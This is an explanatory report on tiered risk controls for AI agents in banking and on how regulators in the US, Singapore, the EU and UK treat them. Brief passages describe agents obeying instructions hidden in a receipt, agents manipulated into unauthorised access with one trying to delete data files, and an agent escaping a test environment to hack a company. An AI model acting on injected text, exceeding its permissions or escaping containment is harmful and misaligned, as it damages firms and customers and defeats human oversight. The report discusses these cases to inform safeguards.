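# Tiered risk management for AI agents in finance, compared with layered controls in other safety-critical industries

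## What is an AI agent in a bank, and what are the four tiers of control?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans steps and takes actions through software tools, such as sending a payment, with limited human direction. Banks, insurers and trading firms have started to give agents work that moves money, affects who gets credit, or involves dealing with customers. Because agents can make mistakes in this work, firms use four tiers of control: automated controls on what the agent tries to do, human review, independent oversight by people outside the team that runs it, and reporting to management. Other industries have used layered controls for much longer. Nuclear engineers use the term "defence in depth" for successive layers of protection, each of which should hold if the one before it fails. Chemical plants, airlines and hospitals have their own versions. How closely a bank's tiers resemble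 these depends on what each tier does and who operates it.

### Scores, text and actions

Banks used AI for decades before agents arrived. A credit-scoring model takes facts about an applicant and gives a number, or a label such as approve or deny. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a market scan for the US nonprofit FinRegLab, describes such models as generally static, meaning that the same inputs produce the same output and the model changes only when its developers refresh it with recent data. A loan officer, or software with fixed rules, then acts on the result.

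A chatbot produces text using a large language model, a system that has learned patterns from vast amounts of writing. The model samples its answers from probabilities, so the same question can get different replies. Many financial firms first used these models as "copilots", which offer an employee a draft and leave the final action to them. Text can still do harm even if no one inside the firm acts on it. *AI Risk Management in the Financial Services Sector* (2026), an Australian framework for risk managers from the Actuaries Institute and UTS Human Technology Institute, includes the case of a chatbot that invents policy terms and leaves customers believing they have insurance cover.

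An agent usually has a language model inside it too, but the software around the model is different. The firm supplies a goal and a set of tools, which are programs that look something up or take an action, such as searching the transaction records, sending an email or issuing a refund. The model writes out a next step, the surrounding software runs the matching tool and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write another step. This repeats until the task is finished or the agent hands it to a person. Some agents only respond to set commands, while others form a strategy and adjust it as they go. A large system may have a master agent that switches many others on and off.

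Trading bots have for years executed transactions within fixed boundaries without a person's approval, but the older ones follow rules that a programmer wrote. A language-model agent works out for itself how to reach a goal, and nobody at the bank has a full list of the ways it might do so.

### One disputed payment

Suppose a retail bank has an AI agent that handles disputed card payments and can issue refunds. A customer writes that she does not recognise a charge of $84. The agent finds the transaction, checks whether she has bought from this merchant before, looks for other complaints about the merchant, and concludes that she should get her money back. It then sends the payment system a refund request with the amount, the card and a reason.

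Automated controls act first, in a fraction of a second. Software compares the request with limits the bank has set, such as no more than $200 per refund, only to the card that made the payment, only once per transaction, and no more than $50,000 a day across all customers. These are runtime controls, which check each action when the agent proposes it. A request over a limit can meet a hard block, which stops the action whatever the user wants, or a soft warning, which a member of staff can dismiss. This tier also includes the kill switch, which halts the agent at once and cancels its pending actions. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, proposed controls of this sort in a June 2026 draft. It asked firms to consider restricting agents' direct access to payment systems and keeping audit trails of their transactions (TechInformed, 2026).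 Runtime controls cannot judge whether a customer's dispute is valid, so a mistaken refund of $84 would pass if it was within the limits.

Disputes officers in the card department carry out the human review. A refund above $200 waits in a queue until an officer reviews the evidence and approves it, and above some higher sum the bank may want two officers to agree. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the Board tells firms in its final guidance of October to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. Officers may also check a sample of the small refunds afterwards, when they can correct an error but not prevent it. They can notice problems that no limit covers, such as three people at one address disputing the same purchase, but they can also fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept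 a machine's output when they should question it.

Independent oversight is the job of people who neither run the agent nor answer for its results. Before the launch, they test it on old disputes with known outcomes and send it messages designed to trick it. Compliance staff compare its refund rules with consumer law. Some months later, internal auditors check that the limits in the software match those in the approved policy, and that the officers read what they approve. These checks matter only if they amount to effective challenge, meaning critical review by people with the skill, independence and standing to get a system changed.

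Management reporting gives the results to senior managers and the board. The head of cards might see weekly counts of refunds, blocked requests and decisions that officers overturned. The board might see a one-page quarterly report of losses and serious failures, which it can compare with its risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk it has agreed to accept. If losses are too high, managers can lower the $200 ceiling or suspend the agent.

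The tiers therefore act on very different timescales. Only the limits and the officers can stop the $84 refund, and the officers probably won't see such a small refund before it is paid. Auditors and directors can change the conditions under which the agent handles later disputes.

### Two meanings of "tiered"

"Tiered" has a second meaning in this field, which people often confuse with the first. Control tiers are layers around a single agent, while risk tiers are classes into which a firm sorts all its uses of AI by the harm each could do. A bank might put a tool that summarises meetings in its lowest risk tier, the refund agent in the middle, and an agent that changes customers' credit limits at the top.

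The risk tier sets how strict the controls are. The meeting tool may need little more than a restriction on which files it can open and an entry in the bank's records. The credit-limit agent may need a human decision on every case and a full independent test before each change. The Financial Stability Board's draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) is based on the same idea, which it calls proportionality, with more robust practices for large, highly connected firms and critical functions, and lighter ones elsewhere. A single classification error therefore weakens every layer of control at once. If the bank wrongly places the credit-limit agent in the lowest tier, the agent gets loose limits, few reviewers and a late audit.

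### The three lines model

Financial firms had a way to divide up this kind of work well before they had agents. In the three lines model, the first line (mainly the business units) takes and manages risk, the second (mainly risk management and compliance) sets standards and challenges the first, and the third is internal audit. Treliant, a consultancy, dates the model to the 1990s in *Board and Management Assume Pivotal Role*, when young risk and control systems were struggling with growing operational problems and legal demands. CPA Québec's *Corporate Governance* recounts that the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's standard-setting body, formally adopted the model in a 2013 position paper under the name "three lines of defense".

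The Institute of Internal Auditors revised the model in July 2020 and dropped "defense" from the name. Its announcement, *IIA Issues Important Update to Three Lines Model* (2020), gave as one reason that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defensive moves. The new version is also looser. It accepts that the boundaries between the lines can blur and that firms can make variations work, which Zack welcomed in *New Three Lines Model a Big Improvement*. The Financial Stability Board and the Australian framework still use the older name in 2026.

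The Board's draft applies this scheme to AI. First-line staff assess the risks and controls of each use, the second line monitors AI risk across the whole firm and makes its own assessments, and the third line gives independent assurance in proportion to the stakes. The Actuaries Institute and UTS Human Technology Institute describe the underlying principle as ensuring that whoever is accountable for deploying AI is not the only judge of the risk it creates.

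The four control tiers do not line up neatly with the three lines.

| Control tier | Who or what acts on the refund agent | Place in the three lines |
|---|---|---|
| Automated controls | Limit-checking software | Mostly first; the second line may set or approve some limits |
| Human review | Disputes officers | Mostly first |
| Independent oversight | Testers, compliance staff, internal auditors | Second and third |
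| Management reporting | Department heads, senior executives, the board | Runs across all three |

The first two rows matter most. A bank with four tiers may have fewer than four independent safeguards, because the card department probably owns the agent, proposes the limits and employs the officers. If a backlog of disputes builds up before Christmas, the head of cards could weaken two tiers at once by asking for the ceiling to rise from $200 to $500 and telling the officers to spend less time on each case.

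The first line can include both technology teams and business units. The Institutes found that in many large Australian organisations, the chief technology officer deploys the AI while the business units are accountable for its value. Risks that only the business understands can then be given too little weight in the decision to deploy. In the refund case, the engineers who wrote the limit checks may never have handled a disputed payment, and the officers may assume that the software checks things it does not.

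### How far agents are in use

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 52% of its industry respondents were adopting agentic AI, with 29% piloting it and 23% at the more mature stages that the Centre labels scaling and transforming. The survey covered 628 organisations in 151 jurisdictions, including AI vendors and regulators. According to Fintech News, it ran between October 2025 and January 2026. Adoption has probably risen since.

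The share of firms in which an agent can send money without a person's approval is likely to be well below the 52% of industry respondents that were adopting agents. Financial technology companies made up 203 of the 352 industry respondents, and 57% of them were adopting agents, against 45% of traditional institutions, so 45% is the better guide for an ordinary bank or insurer. Some 53% of industry respondents spent under $100,000 a year on AI yet still reported high maturity in generative and agentic AI, which suggests that much of this adoption consists of ready-made products. Quick and colleagues also warned that firms sometimes use "agent" for an assistant that gives advice but cannot act. Four of the five most common uses of AI in the survey were back-office functions.

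The Board's draft describes an agent that a large bank had deployed by mid-2026. It looks for new patterns of fraud around the clock and proposes rules to catch them, and the bank's fraud analysts approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent had a part in creating or updating three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and helped to cut fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year compared with the same period a year earlier. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, it cannot show how much of the fall the agent caused. This agent writes rules, which an analyst can take time to read and can withdraw later, whereas the refund agent sends out money that may not come back.

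### Why older controls strain

Most bank controls were developed for employees and single-purpose models. An AI agent has some features of both, but both sets of controls fit it poorly.

Sampling an employee's work once a week is reasonable because people work slowly. A clerk who misreads the refund policy and closes 40 disputes a day will have made at most 200 mistakes by Friday, while an agent that closes 2,000 a day could have made 10,000. Closer review soon requires too many people. If each dispute takes the agent 30 steps and a reviewer needs ten seconds per step, checking one day's work takes about 167 hours, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Checking only the final decisions, at a minute each, takes about four people, but a decision can look sound even if the agent made an earlier mistake, such as matching the charge to the wrong merchant. The Financial Stability Board noted in its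 draft that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and err in any of them, and it called real-time human monitoring impractical as use grows.

Agents also differ from staff in how they handle instructions. The June draft suggested that firms might adapt their personnel controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". The Board removed that advice from the October version, as The Express Tribune reported, and instead asked firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans". A clerk who finds an order to empty an account in a merchant's receipt will ask somebody about it, but a language model takes in the receipt and its real instructions as one stream of text and may follow either. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case from the final guidance in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate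 its agents into trying to enter systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files.

Model risk management, the practices banks use to list, test, approve and monitor their quantitative models, is difficult to apply to agents for a different reason. It suits a credit-scoring model well, because the model does one thing and the bank can compare its scores with whether borrowers repaid their loans. An agent's work is less fixed. Quick and colleagues argued that testing each component alone may not give a full picture of how agents interact with one another and respond to outside events. An outside supplier can also change the underlying model without adequate notice, so an agent may behave differently after the bank has approved it.

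In its draft, the Board accepts that a firm will sometimes need another AI agent, or another form of AI, to monitor the first. That would solve the problem of speed, but it would also replace the reviewer with a second system, which may well make the same mistakes as the first if both run on the same underlying model.

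## What do financial regulators expect of firms that use AI agents?

Most of what financial regulators have written about AI agents is guidance, which a firm can depart from without breaking the law. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act. Guidance can still matter a lot, because the supervisors who inspect banks and insurers judge how well each firm manages its risks and may ask why it ignored the guidance.

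Older laws also apply to firms that use AI agents, whether or not those laws mention AI. A US credit card issuer, for example, must resolve a billing dispute within two billing cycles, and within 90 days at most, whether a clerk or an AI agent handles it. A firm that uses the refund agent therefore has legal duties under every regime, but regimes differ in what they add for agents.

| Regime | Legal force | Firms covered | Treatment of AI agents | Timing |
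|---|---|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance (SR 26-2) | Guidance | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Names and excludes them | Since April 2026 |
| FINRA (US) | Binding supervision rules, non-binding commentary on AI | Broker-dealers | Commentary names them | Commentary from December 2025 |
| Singapore's AI guidelines | Guidance | All financial institutions | Names and includes them | October 2027 and October 2028 |
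| Financial Stability Board's sound practices | Voluntary | All types of financial institution | Names and includes them | Published October 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Law | Providers and users of AI in the EU | Includes them without naming them | Credit-scoring duties from December 2027 |
| UK model risk principles (SS1/23) | Guidance | Banks that use their own models to calculate capital | Does not name them | Since May 2024 |

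### The American exclusion

On 4 April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, a letter on model risk management that American banks worked from for fifteen years. The two agencies asked banks to list their models, validate them before use, subject them to effective challenge and review each one at least once a year.

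On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced that letter with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-13. Validation, monitoring and effective challenge remain, but the amount of each now depends on a model's materiality. Materiality combines the model's exposure (how much of the bank's business its output affects) with the importance of its purpose. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may need only to record it and watch for changes that would increase its materiality. There is no longer an annual minimum. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validation is complete if it explains the model's limitations to the people concerned and decides on suitable controls, such as restrictions on use.

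Agents appear only in a footnote to the guidance, where the agencies call generative and agentic AI models "novel and rapidly evolving" and exclude them from its scope. The agencies add that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that these tools are still subject to oversight and to the expectations that apply to banks in general. That seems the natural reading, but it gives a bank little help in deciding what to build.

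Because of the exclusion, the guidance covers only part of the refund agent. Suppose the agent uses an older statistical model to estimate the probability that a charge is fraudulent. The guidance covers that model, but not the language model that reads the customer's message and decides what to do with the score. It also doesn't cover the software that enforces the $200 limit, because the agencies' definition of a model excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A bank that validated only what the guidance covers would test the fraud score, but leave the agent's decisions and the limits on them to whatever other procedures it has.

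SR 26-2 has little direct force, even for the models it covers. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. In a second footnote, they reserve the right to act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), a letter to the banks it supervises, is slightly narrower, saying that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. A bank with a badly tested agent could therefore face action if the results were bad enough, but it has no agreed description of good testing to check itself against beforehand.

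According to the consultancy Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the earlier guidance applied to all banking organisations, whereas the agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to those with more than $30 billion in assets. It is also relevant to smaller banks with significant exposure to model risk, for instance from unusually complex models. A community bank that buys a ready-made refund agent will usually fall outside the guidance because of both its size and its technology. It is also less likely than a large bank to have specialists who can work out suitable controls from general principles.

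When the agencies published SR 26-2, the OCC's press release announced that they would issue a request for information, seeking public comment on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including agents. As of 9 July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December. Collecting comments would take months and any draft guidance would come after that, so American banks will probably have no federal guidance on agents for much of 2027.

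The political direction is towards lighter supervision, at least for minor uses. *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants lighter regulation of low-risk AI and is working with regulators abroad to emphasise innovation. This broadly fits a tiered approach to risk, but it does not settle what a bank should do about high-risk uses, where the exclusion leaves the most to the bank's own judgement.

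Brokers have more guidance on AI agents than banks do. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for US broker-dealers, has binding rules on supervision that apply whatever technology a firm uses. In its annual oversight report of December 2025, FINRA warned that AI agents may act without a person's approval or beyond the authority their user intended, and that a long chain of steps can make their actions hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider which systems an agent can reach, where a person should step in, how to log what the agent does, and how to restrict it. The report created no new duties, but a compliance officer at a brokerage could turn its suggestions into a first list of controls. SR 26-2 contains nothing comparable for banks.

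### Guidance that names agents

On 7 October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk management for every financial institution it supervises. The guidelines apply to all forms of AI and specifically mention generative AI and AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's policy timeline, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. MAS lets each firm tailor its approach to its own risks, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026).

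A firm that departs from MAS guidelines commits no offence, but MAS can take the departure into account when it assesses how risky the firm is. The guidelines therefore have more practical force than SR 26-2.

MAS expects boards and senior managers to oversee AI risks with clear lines of accountability, which includes setting a risk appetite and approving policies (Benicia Tan, *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector*, 2026). Firms should also identify, assess and manage the risks of their AI, including AI they buy, from development to retirement. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that a firm stays accountable for any AI used in the services it delivers, even if another company developed or operates it. Few banks train their own language models, so this matters for most agents. If a supplier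 changed the model behind the refund agent and the agent began paying false claims, MAS would hold the bank responsible.

The MAS guidelines take effect in two stages. Firms should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems from 7 October 2027, and those on life cycle controls and the necessary skills and resources by 7 October 2028. The order makes sense, since a bank has to know which agents it has before it can decide how to control each one. But the controls closest to an agent's daily work come last, two years after MAS published the guidelines, so a bank could deploy an agent today and replace it before those controls are due.

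MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what agentic AI guidance would be useful beyond its guidelines. Since July 2026, it has also been working with financial firms on the SAFR framework, a separate set of safeguards for agents (Lim, 2026, *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*). In March, it had already published a handbook with case studies, which a consortium of 24 organisations, including banks and insurers, helped to write. Similarly, Singapore's digital ministry takes the view that existing guidelines already cover the risks of agents, but it is reviewing whether the safeguards are adequate (Elysia Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*).

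The Financial Stability Board has the widest reach but the least authority. Its final report of 15 October 2026 lists 12 sound practices for all types of financial institution. Four concern the whole organisation: strategy and oversight, accountability, risk management, and the ability to adapt as AI changes. The other eight concern each use of AI: risk assessment, choice of technology, data, explainability, performance, human oversight, cyber security and outside suppliers. DIGIT notes that the Board calls the practices a flexible framework, not a binding international standard. In its June draft, the Board called them a "menu" and reminded firms that following them would not exempt anyone from local law.

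Of the four control tiers, human review has its own practice in that list, and management reporting comes under strategy and oversight. Automated controls and independent oversight have no practice of their own, so a firm has to gather them from the practices on governance, performance and security. A bank that used the 12 headings as a checklist could complete it without asking whether anything would stop a wrong payment.

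The Board revised its text on agents more than might be expected after a six-week consultation. It added approval triggers and material on documentation, transparency and suppliers, and dropped the comparison with employees. It also called for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and warned that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The Express Tribune reports that the Board attributed the changes to the comments it had received, firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls involved. The revision also followed a July incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. This was one of several incidents that made policymakers worry about whether AI systems would stay within their safeguards.

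### The EU's law on credit and insurance

The EU's AI Act applies its heaviest duties to uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, two of which are in finance. The first is assessing individuals' creditworthiness or giving them a credit score, except when the AI is used to detect fraud. The second is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. The Act has no category for agents, but its definition of an AI system allows for "varying levels of autonomy", which is broad enough to include them.

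The refund agent is therefore probably not high-risk under the Act, even though it moves money. The agent that changes customers' credit limits very likely is, because it has to judge whether a person can repay. A bank might sort its own agents differently, putting one in a high risk tier just because it can send irreversible payments. The Act protects people's rights and safety, while the losses from mistaken refunds fall mostly on the bank.

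A bank's duties depend on whether it is the provider of the system or the deployer, the Act's word for an organisation that uses one. A provider must run a risk management system, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, make the system log events automatically, and design it so that people can oversee and stop it. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Before using a system for credit or for life and health insurance, it must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

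A bank can unintentionally become the provider of a new high-risk system under the Act if it takes a general-purpose AI system and uses it to assess borrowers. Teams build many agents this way, by connecting a general language model to the bank's own data and tools. To reduce duplication, the Act lets financial firms satisfy certain duties, including the deployer's duty to monitor, through the internal governance that financial law already requires.

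The high-risk duties do not yet apply to credit scoring. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) that they will now start on 2 December 2027 for credit and insurance, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Systems already in use when the duties begin will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly. A credit-scoring model might go years without such a change, but an agent may get a new underlying model every few months. How many agents the law covers at first could depend on whether replacing the model counts as a significant design change.

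In the meantime, EU data protection law still restricts European lenders. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A bank could not avoid the restriction by having an employee click "approve" on whatever the credit-limit agent proposed.

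### Britain's reliance on existing rules

The UK has no AI law for finance. Two regulators apply their existing rules to AI instead. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and insurers. *UK financial services AI* (Braidwood, 2026), a software vendor's guide, highlights three of these rules: the Consumer Duty, the senior managers regime and the PRA's model risk principles.

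The Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime bind firms and apply to an agent's work without adjustment. The duty requires a firm to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, so a refund agent that rejected honest claims would be a problem even if it never lost the bank money. The senior managers regime makes named individuals answerable to the regulators for parts of the business. If the refund agent failed badly, the regulators could ask the responsible executive what reasonable steps they had taken to prevent it.

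One question for the Mills Review was whether those duties are clear enough for agents. The FCA launched the review in January 2026 to study how AI could reshape retail finance by 2030 and beyond. The final report, published on 6 July, made seven priority recommendations, according to Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) took the report's main message to be that AI is changing from a back-office tool into a more autonomous part of how firms deliver regulated services. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says that both regimes will stay as they are, though the firm expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI.

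The FCA also undertook to review its perimeter, the boundary between activities that need its authorisation and those that do not. It set a timetable of three to six months, so the review is due by early January 2027. The review matters most for agents that work for customers. Suppose a customer's own agent, supplied by a technology company, moves her savings every week to whichever account pays most. It is unclear whether the technology company is giving regulated advice, or who owes her money back if the agent chooses badly.

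In October the FCA followed up with examples of good practice and areas for improvement, which it updated on 1 December. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on its supervisory work and on schemes in which firms test AI with the regulator's help. Examples are quicker to revise than rules, and a firm can compare its own controls with them, but they do not specify the minimum standard it must meet.

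The PRA's model risk principles (SS1/23) took effect in May 2024. They apply to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. They do not apply to insurers or most small banks. The five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage when a model performs badly. The PRA wrote the principles before AI agents were common, and they do not mention agents.

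Even so, the PRA's SS1/23 fits agents better than the newer American guidance, SR 26-2. Under SR 26-2, a model has to produce quantitative estimates. The PRA accepts qualitative inputs and outputs, so a system that reads a customer's letter and recommends a refund can count as a model. The PRA also asks firms to consider applying the relevant parts of the framework to complex rule-based methods that materially affect business decisions. A British bank could reasonably put the refund agent, its fraud score and perhaps its more complicated limits through one process, while an American bank has to use separate ones.

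### Do agents need rules of their own?

The organisations that answered the Financial Stability Board's consultation agreed on much. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large banks and securities firms, broadly accepted the Board's account of the benefits and risks. So did Better Markets, a US nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, in its *Response to Consultation*. Both welcomed the point that a firm can also create risk by not adopting AI, for example if its fraud detection falls behind. The consultancy Moorhouse, in its own *Response to Consultation*, also thought the Board had described the core benefits accurately. The respondents disagreed about what regulators should do next.

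GFMA asked the Board to keep its practices principles-based, proportionate and technology-neutral, meaning that expectations should depend on the risk of a use and not on the kind of software. It was also concerned that the practices and case studies could come to be treated as requirements. In one case study, a bank's fraud analysts approve every rule its agent proposes, which works because new fraud rules are fairly few and can wait. If supervisors elsewhere treated that case study as a standard and expected a person to approve every action of every agent, the refund agent, which handles 2,000 disputes a day, would be useless.

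Industry in Asia also broadly supported a flexible approach. ASIFMA (2026), the region's securities industry association, strongly supported MAS's aim of promoting responsible adoption while protecting consumers and markets, and MAS reported "strong support" among respondents for principles that allow proportionality. Consultation responses tend to come from firms that will have to comply with the guidelines, so this support is better evidence of what the industry wants than of whether the approach works.

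However, the Board's own drafting gives the industry a good argument. If a regulator had copied the June advice on "synthetic employees" into a binding rule, the law would now require banks to adapt their personnel controls to software, even though the Board has dropped the idea.

Supporters of more specific rules can point to the United States, where an article in American Banker argued that SR 26-2 leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents, themselves. The article cited a report from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025 and that standard insurance policies have significant gaps. The growth in lawsuits is less alarming than it looks because there must have been very few in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot, and because the count covers generative AI in general,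 not bank agents specifically.

Another piece in American Banker replied that the footnote "is not a reprieve". It argued that the agencies left agents out because the technology changes too fast for a fixed framework, that existing expectations still apply, and that more guidance is coming. The two articles are compatible, since a bank has a duty to control its agents but must guess what would satisfy an examiner. For example, it may not know whether it must retest the refund agent each time the supplier updates the language model, or whether a sample of 1% of small refunds is enough. A cautious bank may shelve a useful agent, while a bolder one may release it with weak controls that examiners have no shared standard for judging.

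Whether to mention AI agents by name and whether to prescribe controls are separate choices, though the debate often treats them as one. Singapore and the Financial Stability Board name agents and leave most of the design of controls to firms, while the EU prescribes controls in detail without naming agents. A regulator could therefore describe what is unusual about agents, such as their access to tools and their long chains of steps, without fixing a refund limit for every bank. The Board comes close to this in its final text, where it asks for clear triggers for human approval but lets each firm choose them. GFMA would presumably find that tolerable. The drawback is that one bank could set its trigger at $200 and another at $20,000, and both could claim to follow the same practice.

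Supervisors would then have to find out whether a firm's choices are sensible, and the firm's own account may not be enough. EthicAI, a British company that assesses how organisations govern AI, wrote in its *Response to Consultation* that independent assessors can observe a gap between what organisations attest to and what they do. EthicAI has a commercial interest in saying this because it sells such assessments, but banks have auditors because of the same concern.

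Better Markets and AI Standards Lab raised a problem that neither kind of firm-level guidance would solve. Better Markets considered the Board's list of risks comprehensive "at the level of the individual institution". AI Standards Lab argued that firms can each adopt AI sensibly and compliantly and still create sector-wide risks that no firm's controls would detect. If several banks judge borrowers with the same algorithm, they will all reject the same people. Buying from different suppliers may not help, because different products can fail in the same way. AI Standards Lab suggested that supervisors may be the ones who should watch for such patterns, because they can compare many banks, whereas each bank sees only its own agents.

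## How does a firm decide how much control each agent needs?

Because regulators leave most of the design of controls to firms, each bank needs its own procedure for sorting its agents into risk tiers. The bank lists every use of AI, scores each for the harm it could do, assigns it a tier, applies that tier's controls, and rescores it when its tools or permissions change. Aviation and medical-device regulators sort software by possible harm in a broadly similar way. An agent's tier depends heavily on who scores it and how the bank combines the scores.

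### Building the inventory

A bank can't score an agent it doesn't know about, so it needs a list of its agents, usually called an AI inventory. The inventory should give each agent's owner, purpose, underlying model, supplier, data, tools and current tier. The tools are easy to leave out, but a risk manager learns much more from "can issue refunds to payment cards" than from "customer service assistant".

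An inventory built by sending every team a form can miss agents, because people forget to report them and may not notice that an update has added one to a product they already use. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), written by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations in any sector, describes a better method. It recommends that one central system issue and track every agent's identity and permissions, with each identity tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. If the payment system rejects any agent without a registered identity, a team has to register its agent before the agent can use that system. This still misses an agent that works through an employee's own login, or one that runs entirely inside a supplier's product.

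Many firms probably need to improve how they assess AI risk. In a 2025 survey that the Actuaries Institute and UTS Human Technology Institute drew on, fewer than half of 27 Australian financial respondents assessed the risks of their internal AI use, and fewer than one in three had AI-specific items on their risk register. Yet 74% rated their risk management as effective for AI. The sample is small and leans towards large organisations, which if anything should be better at managing these risks.

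### What makes an agent risky

IMDA treats risk as a combination of impact and likelihood. Impact depends on how much error the business can tolerate, whether the agent handles sensitive data, whether it can change things or only read them, and whether anyone can undo the changes. Likelihood depends on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of its task and of the system around it, and how far the firm relies on a supplier whose product it can't fully inspect. Access to external systems affects both impact and likelihood, because an agent can leak data through them and attackers can use them to send it instructions. IMDA added supplier reliance and system complexity to its January version in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. A bank will also want to count the people an agent affects, since one faulty rule can reach every customer.

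Autonomy and tools matter more for agents than for older models. A credit-scoring model can only produce a score, so banks concentrate on how accurate the score is and how much business depends on it. The worst an agent can do depends on its tools. Suppose a bank tries the same language model, which misreads one dispute in fifty, with different tools. If the model can only read the files, a misreading leads to a bad memo. If it has a refund tool, the bank loses money. If it has a general payment tool, a fraudster's message might cause it to send money anywhere.

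IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of actions it can take, from its autonomy, its freedom to decide how to pursue its goal. One agent may have twenty tools but need permission for every step, while another has a single read-only tool and works unsupervised. A bank can restrict either action-space or autonomy, but removing a tool is usually more dependable because limits on autonomy often rely on a person paying attention.

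For autonomy, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposed five levels, each named after the role left to the user:

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs every action |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives expertise and preferences when the agent asks |
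| 4 | Approver | Steps in when the agent fails, reaches a risky point or needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | Watches the activity logs and can press an emergency off switch |

IMDA uses four similar levels, without the consultant. Naming the levels after people's roles helps a bank see what staff the agent will need. It also shows that one agent can sit at two levels, since the disputes officer is an approver for a $300 refund but at best an observer for the $84 refund. A bank that records a single level for the whole agent should record the higher one.

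The approver level also depends on how people behave. Feng and colleagues leave open how to prevent users from disengaging and giving meaningless approvals. If officers approve every refund in two seconds, the agent is in practice at level 5, even if the inventory lists it at the approver level.

### How published schemes assign tiers

For banks in Singapore, the most relevant scheme is the toolkit that MAS published in March 2026 with an industry consortium, Project MindForge. Singapore Law Watch's *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* lists DBS, OCBC, Standard Chartered and BlackRock among the participants, and describes a 26-page handbook for executives and a 173-page one for staff who do the work. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*, the longer handbook follows the order of MAS's then-proposed guidelines, in which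 a firm identifies its uses of AI, assesses the materiality of each, builds an inventory, and then applies controls throughout the life cycle.

The shorter handbook has 17 "considerations". Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* reports that these include controls proportionate to each use's materiality, extra checks on third-party AI, and a process for recording and reviewing changes. According to FF News, MAS intends to update the longer handbook to reflect its supervisory expectations, so a Singapore bank would be unwise to ignore it.

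The US Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which the Treasury released in February 2026, uses a questionnaire to place a firm at a stage of AI adoption. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* explains that the framework sorts its controls by stage so that firms can scale their efforts. Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* says that more than 100 financial institutions helped to develop it, and that many of its 230 control objectives are linked to named owners and to evidence that should withstand an audit. Sorting controls by stage suits a small bank with little AI. But a bank that has barely started may choose a refund agent as its first project, and because the adoption stage doesn't measure how dangerous that agent is, the bank also needs to score the agent itself.

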